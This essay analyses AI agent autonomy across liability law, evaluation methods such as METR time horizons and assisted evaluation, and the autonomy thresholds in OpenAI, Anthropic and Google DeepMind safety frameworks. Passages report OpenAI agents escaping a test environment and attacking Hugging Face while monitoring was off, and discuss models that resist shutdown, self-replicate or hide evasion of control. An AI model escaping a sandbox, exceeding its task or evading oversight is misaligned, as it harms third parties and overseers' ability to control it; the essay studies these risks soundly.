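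The comparison with employees has a weakness, because employers can sometimes avoid paying for harm done by an employee who was acting entirely outside the job. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wonders whether the owners of a rogue AI will likewise argue that it exceeded its duties. A California court might well see that as the forbidden defence in different words. The argument is also less convincing for software than for people, because an employee who acts outside the job does so for private reasons, while an agent that exceeds its task is usually still using tools and access that the business gave it.

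### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Under consumer law, responsibility falls mainly on the business that deals with the customer. Under product liability law, the manufacturer can also be liable. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) explicitly treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or the vendor's servers. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product.

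Liability under the new directive is strict. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

A court must consider how the manufacturer presented the product, including its instructions. A manual that requires human approval helps the vendor show what safety it promised. Advertising the agent as able to run unattended raises the level of safety that people may expect, much as sales material helps define an AI system's intended purpose under the AI Act. But the court must also consider reasonably foreseeable use, and according to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer can't make a defective product safe by adding warnings. A vendor that knows its customers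 turn off approval therefore can't rely solely on the manual's requirement to use it.

The court also has to consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes. This resembles AB 316 but goes further, because a plaintiff in a California negligence case still has to show that the developer was careless.

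The directive counts a product as within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates to it, so an agent could run all weekend unsupervised and still be under the vendor's control. Manufacturers could previously defend themselves by showing that a product had no defect when they first sold it. Under the new rules, this continuing control keeps them liable for defects caused by their later updates or by their failure to supply an update needed for safety.

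If the lender's conduct and a defect in the agent together cause the damage, the lender's role doesn't reduce what the vendor owes the injured person. The vendor can only try to recover part of the money from the lender afterwards.

All this would help the borrower less than it seems, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as late fees and a damaged credit record after a lender's agent pushes someone into default. It compensates people for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data they don't use professionally, such as family photos that an agent deletes.

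### Amazon v. Perplexity: whose permission an agent needs

An agent can also harm a company that never agreed to deal with it. Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent, can enter a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon sued Perplexity in federal court in California in November 2025. It alleged that Perplexity had disguised the agent as an ordinary browser and kept it running after Amazon told the company to stop. Perplexity answered that Comet acts for the customer, with the customer's permission, and doesn't need Amazon's.

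In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's authorisation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused her order later that month while it considered Perplexity's appeal. A preliminary injunction rests on a prediction about who will win, so it doesn't decide the case.

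This dispute is about two permissions from different people. A customer can let an agent buy groceries without asking first, but the shop can still refuse the agent access. The Ninth Circuit had already separated the two in Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), when it held that a company acted without authorisation by continuing to use Facebook accounts after Facebook had told it to stop, even though the account holders had agreed.

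Perplexity's argument depends on treating Comet as an extension of the customer, which plays down the agent's independence even though that independence is much of the product's appeal. If Comet's visit to Amazon is the customer's visit, the customer probably has to answer for a wrong order too. American rules on "electronic agents" already allow software to make binding deals that no person has reviewed.

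Amazon relies partly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, which also allows criminal charges. Zweifel-Keegan argues in *A view from DC* that consumer protection liability extends to what a company's autonomous agents do, but that criminal hacking laws may not be so broad. A company could therefore owe its customers compensation for an agent's actions even if prosecutors could not charge those actions as hacking.

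### The gap that some lawyers see for model developers

Most of these rules reach the company that deals with the injured person. They less easily reach the company that trained the model, which may have sold access to a vendor that built an agent and sold it to a lender. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) argues that there are essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially for model developers. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) also calls current law inadequate and proposes three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

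A borrower who sued the model's developer for negligence would face several problems. The developer could argue that it couldn't have foreseen how this lender would handle hardship requests. The borrower would have to identify a precaution that would have prevented the mistake, which is difficult when even specialists can't fully explain a model's output. And courts in Britain and America are generally reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses against a company that had no contract with the claimant and didn't advise them.

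There is also an argument against penalising the developer. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, dissented in 2024 when the agency penalised Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews. According to Zweifel-Keegan, Ferguson argued that punishing a developer because others could misuse a multipurpose tool stretched the agency's powers and risked discouraging innovation. This is reasonable for a tool that does only what its user asks, but less convincing when an agent causes harm that no user asked for, because no user has misused it.

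Others reply that existing law is good enough. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites Judge Frank Easterbrook, who argued in the 1990s that cyberspace no more needed its own body of law than horses did, because general principles could solve most of its problems. In AI court cases so far, plaintiffs have pointed to things people did, such as designing a tool that discriminates, using an algorithm to fix prices or carelessly letting children talk to a harmful chatbot. The committee thinks ordinary principles can deal with such cases.

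But it says this is unlikely to last indefinitely. It describes future cases where an AI does something that its owner didn't want and that nobody can trace to a design choice. Fraud and discrimination claims that require proof of intent would also be difficult, since it is unclear whose intent would count.

I find the reply convincing for deployers but much less so for model developers. A deployer has always made decisions that a court can examine, such as which tools to connect and whether to require approval. A model developer has made decisions too, but outsiders can rarely see them. Under the EU directive, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, which could include the developer of a model used in someone else's agent. Both measures make it easier to prove a case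 against the developer without having to decide how autonomous the model was.

California's suit against OpenAI may show how far existing law applies when the developer runs the agents itself. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state sued on 16 November 2026 over OpenAI agents that left a test environment and attacked another company's systems. The state alleges that this was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, but no court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI built the agents, ran them and designed the test, so it can't blame a careless deployer, and the arguments are likely to centre on what it could have foreseen.

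### A wrong refusal on a Sunday

The invented lender's case is less simple. Suppose a borrower loses their job and asks to postpone a payment, which the lender's own rules allow. The agent mistakes a one-off redundancy payment for regular income and refuses. It is Sunday and automatic approval is on, so nobody reads the refusal letter before it goes out. The lender then charges a late fee and reports a missed payment to the credit agencies.

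The borrower's simplest claim is against the lender, under the loan contract, consumer law or data protection law. The lender can't defend itself by saying the agent decided on its own, because AB 316 forbids that defence in California and British regulators would treat the refusal like an employee's. If the loan contract or the law entitled the borrower to a postponement, the lender will probably have to put things right, and nobody needs to establish the agent's autonomy level. The definitions matter more when the lender, the vendor and the employee argue about who was at fault.

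| Party | Definition it would cite | Its evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Designed autonomy | The manual says an employee approves every refusal | The vendor built the setting that removes the employee |
| Lender | Capability | The vendor sold an agent that could send refusals unattended | A setting doesn't prove that the agent decides well |
| Employee | Exercised autonomy | The log shows that nobody reviewed the refusal | The log also shows the ten-second approvals on weekdays |

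The vendor would say that it designed an agent with a human approver and that the lender removed the approver. This argument is good if the setting carried a clear warning or the lender had to request it specifically. It is much weaker if the vendor advertised weekend operation or knew that many customers used the setting. As with Autopilot on a county road, the software allowed what the manual ruled out. The vendor could have prevented this mismatch by excluding refusals from automatic approval.

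The lender would say that it relied on the product as sold. It didn't write the software, and it may not have known that the agent confuses redundancy payments with wages. If the vendor knew this and didn't tell the lender, much of the blame should move to the vendor. But the lender chose to send refusals without review, which saved it a weekend's staff wages, and it could have held the letters until Monday at almost no cost.

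The lender could also argue that turning off approval made no difference, because an employee who spends ten seconds on each refusal would probably have approved this one too. AB 316 allows this kind of evidence about causation, and it might defeat a claim that rests only on the missing Sunday approval. But the lender would be admitting that its weekday approvals don't work, which is close to conceding that the weekday refusals are solely automated under the GDPR too. The borrower could then amend the complaint to say that the lender had no adequate review on any day.

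The employee has the easiest position, because they weren't working, hadn't chosen the setting and couldn't have stopped the letter. A rule like the one for driving levels would still treat a careless approver as the approver, but the lender had removed that role on Sundays. If the same refusal had gone out on a Tuesday, the employee's name would be on the approval, and the lender might be tempted to blame them. That would be unfair if the lender had set a pace of 200 refusals a day, and it wouldn't help the lender against the borrower, because employers generally answer for careless work that their staff do for them.

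The model's developer would probably say that it supplied a general-purpose model and that the vendor decided what the agent could do with it. The borrower would have little reason to add the developer to the case unless someone could show that the developer had concealed a known fault.

How the vendor and the lender share the cost may depend more on their contract than on these definitions. Software contracts often limit the vendor's liability, for example to a year's fees. If the agent made the same mistake with thousands of borrowers before anyone noticed, the lender could prove that the vendor was mostly at fault and still recover only a small part of what it had paid out.

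## How evaluations measure autonomy, and why the results differ

In the dispute over the Sunday refusal, the lender relies on the agent's capability, which nobody has tested. The driving levels don't help, because manufacturers assign them and nobody measures them. Evaluators try to measure AI agents' autonomy in at least three ways. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, score an agent by reading its code without running it. Feng and colleagues propose running the agent and adding human help until it passes. The evaluator METR times people on a set of tasks, has agents attempt the same tasks without help, and reports how long a task the agents can complete, measured by the time people take.

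| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What "autonomy" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code inspection | The program around the model | A low, middle or high score on each of five attributes | What the software lets the agent do, and which human checks it contains |
| Assisted evaluation | A running agent, test tasks, a standby user and a pass mark | A level from 1 to 5 | How little help the agent needs to pass |
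| Time horizon | A running agent and tasks with known human times | A length of time | How hard a task the agent can do with no help |

### Reading the code

Cihon and colleagues study "decision autonomy", an AI system's ability to carry out decisions without human oversight. They look for it in the orchestration code, the software that connects the model to its tools and its user. Their test case is AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. An inspector gives each AutoGen application a low, middle or high score on five attributes:

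- Actions: the agent can only converse, can use a fixed set of tools, or can run any code.
- Environment: the agent works under limits on internet access, memory and computing power, inside a container that protects the host machine, or with open access to both the internet and the machine.
- Orchestration: the developer fixes the order of steps, the order is flexible but the number of steps is finite, or nothing sets an end.
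- Human in the loop: the agent always consults the user, consults the user only about when to stop, or never does.
- Observability: the user gets a dashboard or explanations, only logs exist, or there are no logs.

Many of the answers can be found in a single line of the program. For instance, AutoGen's human input setting can be "always", "terminate" or "never", which match the three human-in-the-loop scores.

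Three researchers scored ten applications. Eight of the applications got the highest score for actions, and seven never consulted the user. The researchers' overall agreement was 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. They agreed most on orchestration (0.67) and least on actions (0.30). Agreement on actions was low partly because developers can add their own tools or a second framework, which are harder to find than a setting.

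Even a clear setting can be misleading. An AutoGen agent set to "always" asks for human input after every step, but it may continue after a delay if the developer has also given it an automatic reply. Agents made of several sub-agents are even harder to score. In two of the applications, Dream Team and GraphRag_Ollama, one sub-agent involves a person, while the sub-agents that do the work run without human involvement. The raters gave Dream Team the highest autonomy score for this attribute and GraphRag_Ollama the lowest. The person may be a fallback in one and the main source of input in the other, but a buyer who saw only the scores would think the two had opposite designs.

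Cihon and colleagues also don't say whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is more or less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools. They suggest that the answer depends on what kind of action the approval covers.

In the lender's case, an inspector reading the code would find the approval step, see that it applies only to refusals, and find the setting that removes it at weekends. This would show that a manual mentioning only approval by an employee is incomplete. Code inspection can provide some of the outside check that J3016 lacks, because the inspector examines the design the vendor built as well as the one it described. The inspector couldn't tell from the code that the employee spends ten seconds on each refusal, or that the agent mistakes redundancy payments for wages.

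Inspection is inexpensive, and the agent can't do damage during the test. It also shows how much default settings matter. Most of the applications kept AutoGen's defaults, although one, Composio, consistently ran code outside the protective container.

### Adding help until the agent passes

Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check, but object that it misses how the agent and its user interact. They propose "assisted evaluation", which works as follows:

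1. The evaluator chooses a set of tasks and a pass mark, T. The agent attempts the tasks with nobody helping. If it reaches T on all the main tasks, it is Level 5.
2. If it falls short, a standby user joins and gives only the kind of help typical of Level 4, such as approving or rejecting actions. The user can be a person or another AI agent, and keeps a record of the help.
3. If the agent still falls short, the user adds help typical of Level 3, such as advice and preferences, and then of lower levels.
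4. When the agent reaches T, the evaluator reads the record and assigns the level that matches the help given.

An agent at Level 1 would need five rounds. To save money, the evaluator can start at the level that seems likely, then reduce the help if the agent passes or increase it if the agent fails.

Feng and colleagues only sketch this test and report no trial of it, so the numbers here are invented. An evaluator gives the lender's agent 100 requests with automatic approval switched on, and it decides 88 correctly. In a second round, an employee checks the agent's refusals, and the number of correct decisions rises to 96. If the threshold T is 85, the agent passes alone and is Level 5, but if T is 95, it passes only with the employee's checks and is Level 4. The same agent, given the same requests, can therefore be rated at either level depending on the threshold.

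Choosing T means deciding how many mistakes are acceptable. A lender that wants to clear a backlog might accept 85, but the borrowers who received the 12 wrong decisions probably wouldn't. A level from this test means little unless the evaluator publishes T with it.

The result also depends on how the evaluator defines a task. Suppose the agent granted 62 requests, 60 of them correctly, and refused 38, 28 of them correctly, for a total of 88 correct decisions. If the evaluator treats refusals as a separate main task, the agent gets 74% of them right and fails at T = 85. The employee then catches eight of the ten wrong refusals, which raises the score on refusals to 95% and makes the agent Level 4. No employee could raise the overall total above 98, because nobody reviews the two wrong grants.

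The result also depends on who helps. If the employee caught only one wrong refusal in ten, close to the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers blocked dangerous commands, the second round would end at 89. At T = 95, the evaluator would then have to go on to Level 3 help. A careless approver would therefore make the same agent look less autonomous.

A hundred requests is also a small sample. An agent that gets 88 right could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 80% to 93%, so at T = 85, another hundred requests might well put the agent at a different level.

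### Whether the test fits its authors' definition

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability, but they rate an agent as Level 5 if it passes their test without help. If the vendor replaced the model with a better one and kept the design the same, the lender's agent could move from Level 4 to Level 5. The first round of the test is in effect a capability benchmark, and they describe it as an evaluation of the agent's "fully autonomous capabilities".

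Feng and colleagues say an evaluation should measure how much user involvement an agent *requests*, but their procedure finds the least involvement it *needs*. An overconfident agent might need a great deal of involvement and request none, because requests depend on the approval settings and on the agent's judgement about when to ask, while need depends on capability and on T.

Evaluators could fix part of the problem by leaving the agent's approval settings on, though the procedure doesn't say whether they should. With the lender's weekday settings, all 38 refusals would wait in the queue during the first round because nobody is there to approve them. The agent would finish only the 62 grants and get 60 right, so it would fail whether T was 85 or 95. With a person approving refusals, it would get 96 right and pass at both thresholds. It would then be Level 4 either way, and a better model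 couldn't raise it to Level 5, because the agent's design requires that person.

This fix doesn't work for a weak agent with no checks. Suppose the vendor sells an agent that never consults anyone and gets 60 of 100 requests right. By the definition it is Level 5, since the developer designed it to run without a user. In the test it fails when it works alone, so it gets a lower level, which describes help that nobody will give it in practice. This mistake is dangerous because a low level suggests close supervision.

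The definition and the test are compatible if the test result is treated as a ceiling, the highest level at which the agent meets the chosen standard. The developer can still choose a lower level. Zheng and colleagues use their capability score this way, and it suits the "autonomy certificates" that Feng and colleagues propose, in which an independent body would state the maximum level at which an agent may operate. But a ceiling doesn't measure designed autonomy. Feng and colleagues also want a certificate to show that an agent behaves at its stated level and no higher. Passing a test with approvals doesn't prove that the agent would wait for them, so the certifier would still have to check the settings.

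Assisted evaluation is most useful for showing how close a failed agent came to passing. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money alone with one that fails unless its user gives a simple approval. A test that allows no help would identify only the first as a risk, although the two are similarly risky in practice.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, the human working time of tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure it used before its update of November 2026:

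1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to estimate the time instead.
2. The agent attempts each task six times, with tools but without human help. Reviewers check for runs in which the agent cheated.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. The time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%.

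The curve has the form p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b), where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, H is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, p is one half. If H were 27 hours and b were 1 (chosen for easy arithmetic), the agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 6 hours 45 minutes. A company that can't tolerate failure half the time therefore needs a much shorter figure than H.

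In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure is doubling about every 3.6 months, which would make it roughly ten times larger in a year.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because including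 people who gave up increases a task's estimated length.

A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans doesn't always raise its difficulty for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for an AI system than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

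The kind of task matters even more. METR (2026) reported in January that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, and that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. The November update included tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the group's standard for an employee.

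A 27-hour horizon is thus good evidence that a model can do long, well-specified software tasks, but weak evidence of how well it would handle a hardship request. Such a request takes a person a few minutes but may depend on what the borrower meant by one sentence.

### Nearly five hours against 42 minutes

A time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI spends on it. METR says explicitly that the figure is not the length of time an agent can work alone, although people easily mistake it for that.

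As of early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, the 99.9th percentile of turn length was about 42 minutes. Both figures are now out of date, but there are still good reasons not to compare them, even though they make it look as if the model could work seven times longer than almost anyone let it.

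The nearly five hours are how long the work would take a person, while the 42 minutes are how long the agent ran. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. If an agent were five times faster, it could do three and a half hours of human work in a 42-minute turn, and most of the gap would disappear.

Changing the units wouldn't make the figures comparable, though. The time horizon is defined at a set success rate, whereas a turn counts towards the 42 minutes even if the work was useless. A turn also ends when the agent asks a question or the user interrupts, so one task can take many turns.

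Anthropic argued from its data that models can handle more autonomy than users give them. That may be true, but the difference between these two numbers doesn't show it. A fair test would be to rerun the tasks that users supervised, this time without supervision, and compare the results.

### A 12-hour time horizon and Mirsky's Level 2

A model with a long time horizon can run agents with a low autonomy level. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Two of the agents in *Agents of Chaos* ran on that model, and the rest ran on Kimi K2.5. All could send email and run commands, but the paper places them at Mirsky's Level 2 because they didn't reliably recognise when to hand a task back to their owner. This placement is a judgement rather than a test score, and the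 paper says only that the agents "appear to operate" at that level.

The two results don't conflict. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear success criteria and nobody to answer questions, so an agent would get no credit for correctly recognising that it should stop and ask. On Mirsky's scale, that ability separates Level 2 from Level 3. Code inspection would produce a third result, because an agent that can run any command gets the highest score for actions, however bad its judgement about when to stop.

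Evaluators could test part of what Level 3 requires. Lassiter and Bent list a measure of whether an agent's stated confidence separates its successes from its failures. The evaluator pairs every correct decision with every wrong one and calculates the share of pairs in which the agent was more confident in the correct decision. The lender's agent, with 88 correct decisions and 12 wrong ones, would have 1,056 pairs. If it was more confident in the correct decision in 950 of them, it would score 0.90, while confidence stated at random would score about 0.50. If the agent scored high, the lender could send low-confidence requests to the employee and let the others through. The agent would still need a way to recognise unusual cases, such as a letter about a death, because it might be confident but wrong about them.

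### Why most autonomy tests measure capability

In their 2026 compendium of agent evaluations, Lassiter and Bent find that most autonomy evaluations rely on capability benchmarks. They agree with Feng and colleagues that these benchmarks aren't enough, and that evaluators should also measure how much user involvement an agent requests.

They give no count to support "majority", and their example, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, is a poor one. It classifies agents and is not a benchmark, and its levels depend partly on human oversight. A clearer example is a 2024 METR scale that Cihon and colleagues summarise. It grades AI systems by the length of task they can do, with tasks of up to a few hours at Level 3, a day at Level 4, and weeks or months at Level 5. A model with a 27-hour horizon would be at about Level 4 even if its user approved every command.

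Capability benchmarks are probably appealing partly for practical reasons. A computer can score thousands of runs overnight, while a test with a standby user requires a person, or a second agent that behaves like a real user. Capability is also a property of the model and its tools, so one result can serve many customers, but how closely people supervise an agent has to be measured separately for each deployment.

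None of the three methods measures that supervision, but the compendium lists one statistic that could help, the human intervention rate. This is the share of tasks in which a supervisor has to approve, reverse or otherwise correct an action. Lassiter and Bent class it as a safety metric.

For the lender, the result would depend on what counts as stepping in. If every approval counts, the weekday rate for refusals is 100%. If only corrections count and the employee overturns one refusal in 200, the rate is 0.5%. At weekends it is zero either way. Using the same week's log, a vendor could quote 100% to advertise close human oversight or 0.5% to advertise an agent that rarely needs help.

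## What a claim about autonomy promises, in safety documents and in advertising

Companies tend to argue in safety documents that a system can't do too much alone, and in advertising that it can do a great deal alone. A vendor that can calculate a human intervention rate of either 100% or 0.5% from the same log will probably quote whichever figure suits the audience.

Within three days, OpenAI presented one model's autonomy as a danger and then as a selling point. On 1 September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step", and therefore needed stronger safeguards. On 3 September, it released GPT-6 Astra and said the model probably marked the start of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Franzen (2026) notes in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that OpenAI has long defined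 AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Both statements could be true, but they describe what the model can do, so neither would help a customer predict when Astra stops to ask.

### How OpenAI's autonomy category changed

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which models need special safeguards, in December 2023. One of its categories was "Model Autonomy". The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), split that category into three:

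- AI self-improvement: the ability to speed up AI research, including work on the model's own capability.
- Long-range autonomy: the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without a human directing it.
- Autonomous replication and adaptation: the ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources, to the point of causing severe harm.

Of the three, only self-improvement has thresholds that trigger safeguards. OpenAI put the other two in a research list because it thought the ways they could cause harm were not yet understood well enough. Most people would probably call an agent autonomous if it worked for weeks without direction, but OpenAI's framework has no threshold for that alone.

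A model reaches the "High" threshold for self-improvement if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. An agent that asked permission before every command could meet this definition, because it concerns the effect on research, not whether people are involved. The "Critical" threshold is fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognise it by a superhuman research agent, or by several months in which new generations of model arrived in a fifth of the time they took in 2024. OpenAI must tighten its security when a model reaches High, and at Critical it must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

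In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model OpenAI had released to customers that reached the High threshold, while GPT-6.2 Sol fell below it, according to the system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). These two ratings are comparable because OpenAI applied the same definition to both models at the same time. A "medium" rating for autonomy from before April 2025 has no equivalent today, because OpenAI has dropped both the word "medium" and the category it applied to.

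Small differences in wording matter even within one version of the framework. Its Critical threshold for cybersecurity requires a model to find and develop attacks "without human intervention", or to carry out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal. *Path to Astra* paraphrases "without human intervention" as nobody "guiding each step". A model that needs someone to press "continue" once during an attack would easily fit the paraphrase, but it would not meet the framework's first criterion if you read it literally. The paraphrase describes the danger better, but a reader can't tell from it how OpenAI would have treated a borderline model.

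OpenAI has a second set of tiers in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which explains how the company meets California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The three tiers for "loss of control" combine a model's level of autonomy with its ability to deceive and its potential for unauthorised action. Tier 3 describes a model that outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods and can hide that it is evading human control. A model that could work alone for months but was very bad at hiding its actions would not fit neatly into any tier. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, apart from the risks of self-improvement.

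The two documents also define serious harm differently. The legal framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model could therefore pose a "systemic risk" under the legal framework but not a "severe" one under the Preparedness Framework, even if everyone agreed about what it can do.

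### Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in September 2023 with "AI Safety Levels", which matched levels of capability to required safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't implement the safeguards in time, as GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Feng and colleagues note that the policy treated "low-level autonomous capabilities" as a sign of significantly higher risk.

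By October 2024, the policy had a threshold for AI research, which a model would cross by either fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic or dramatically accelerating the growth of AI capability. In March 2025, Anthropic split these into two thresholds, according to the announcement quoted in AI for Less Suffering's *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The change was sensible because replacing a junior researcher is very different from dramatically speeding up the whole field.

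Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February 2026, reorganised the policy around industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap and regular risk reports with external review, and moved the AI Safety Levels to an appendix. Version 3.4 (2026) keeps that structure. The third version also describes a sabotage risk from systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets and that can operate autonomously to a moderate degree. Reliance and access depend on how people use a model, so this part of the policy covers more than capability, whereas OpenAI's thresholds are mostly limited to capability.

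In May 2024, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also had an autonomy category, which covered a model that could acquire resources and use them to run additional copies of itself. The company later dropped this as a separate category. The September 2025 version has one threshold for AI that has already made AI progress substantially faster, and another for AI that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost.

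| Threshold | What the model must do | Yardstick | Could a closely supervised agent meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (2025) | Help like an engineer assigned to every researcher | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | Yes |
| OpenAI, Critical (2025) | Automate AI research, shown by superhuman skill or a fivefold speed-up | OpenAI's progress in 2024 | Only through the speed-up |
| Anthropic, lower research threshold (2025) | Fully automate an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic's own staff | No |
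| Google DeepMind, acceleration (2025) | Make AI progress substantially faster | Past rates of progress | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, automation (2025) | Fully automate any AI research team's work | Google's own teams | No |

All three companies started with a broad idea of autonomy and now focus mostly on AI research. Readers can compare that shift across the companies and see whether a threshold depends on the absence of people. But they can't rank one company's ratings against another's, because a model at OpenAI's High threshold might fail to replace one junior researcher at Anthropic, and a model that replaced that researcher might do little for senior staff at OpenAI.

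The yardsticks are also hard for outsiders to check, since few people outside Anthropic know what its entry-level researchers do. The online essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that self-improvement was the only tracked category without external evaluators in the system card for an earlier model, GPT-5.5. The biology and cybersecurity tests each had at least two. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal group determines whether a model has crossed a threshold, and third parties evaluate models when feasible and when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it. Car manufacturers similarly assign their own driving automation levels, but a mistake about an AI model could affect many more people.

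### The safety claim that a model can't act alone

Once a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI has to argue that its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI lists several claims that could support this argument when the worry is that a model might act against its developer's wishes. One is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", meaning the model can't carry out the harmful task by itself. Others are that the model follows human values or instructions, that people and other AI systems would catch it in time, and that its permissions prevent it from doing damage.

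The claim that a model can't do something is attractive because it needs no safeguards, but it is also the claim most likely to become false. A new model, better tools or a cleverer prompt can all undermine it. OpenAI treats the result of a capability test as a lower limit on what a model may do in real use, so it is difficult to prove that a model lacks a capability. With time horizons doubling every few months, a developer would need to repeat the argument for almost every release.

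When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, monitoring wasn't running on the model that escaped because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's account in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. For models at least as capable as Sol, OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). If staff can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity.

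This is a claim about oversight, and an outsider with access could test it by setting off an alarm and timing the response. OpenAI also promised in August to develop the Preparedness Framework further to better reflect the environments in which models operate. The November ratings still used the High and Critical thresholds.

Feng and colleagues' objection to tests that allow no help also applies to thresholds based on what a model does unaided. Anthropic and Google DeepMind used the ability to complete certain multi-step tasks alone as a sign of risk, so an agent that needs one simple approval to earn money would stay below the threshold.

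How much protection a required human approval offers depends on who gives it. A criminal user will approve the harmful action, so a threshold that excludes agents needing approval would miss a dangerous one. If the danger is that the agent itself misbehaves, an honest user's approval is a barrier, though a weak one when most people approve without checking. Tests for a misuse threshold should therefore allow simple human help, while tests for whether a model could escape control can reasonably allow none. OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement largely avoids the problem because it counts the help a model gives to people.

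### Autonomy certificates

The autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose would cap an agent's level only for a particular model with particular prompts and tools, in a particular environment. The process would go like this:

1. The developer gives an independent body a working copy of the agent, privately deployed for testing.
2. The developer also submits an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a stated level and no higher.
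3. The body runs its own private tests against the objectives in the case.
4. If the agent passes, the body issues a certificate. If it fails, the developer can revise the agent or the case and apply again.
5. When the tools, the model or the environment change, the developer applies for renewal, which may be quicker if the change is minor.

The independent body could be a government institute, a non-profit organisation such as METR or a company. The agent would carry its certificate in its metadata, so that other developers and agents could read it. This would help anyone building a system from several agents. If all the agents were at Level 1, each would wait for instructions, and if all were at Level 5, they might communicate so little that the system would be hard to steer or audit.

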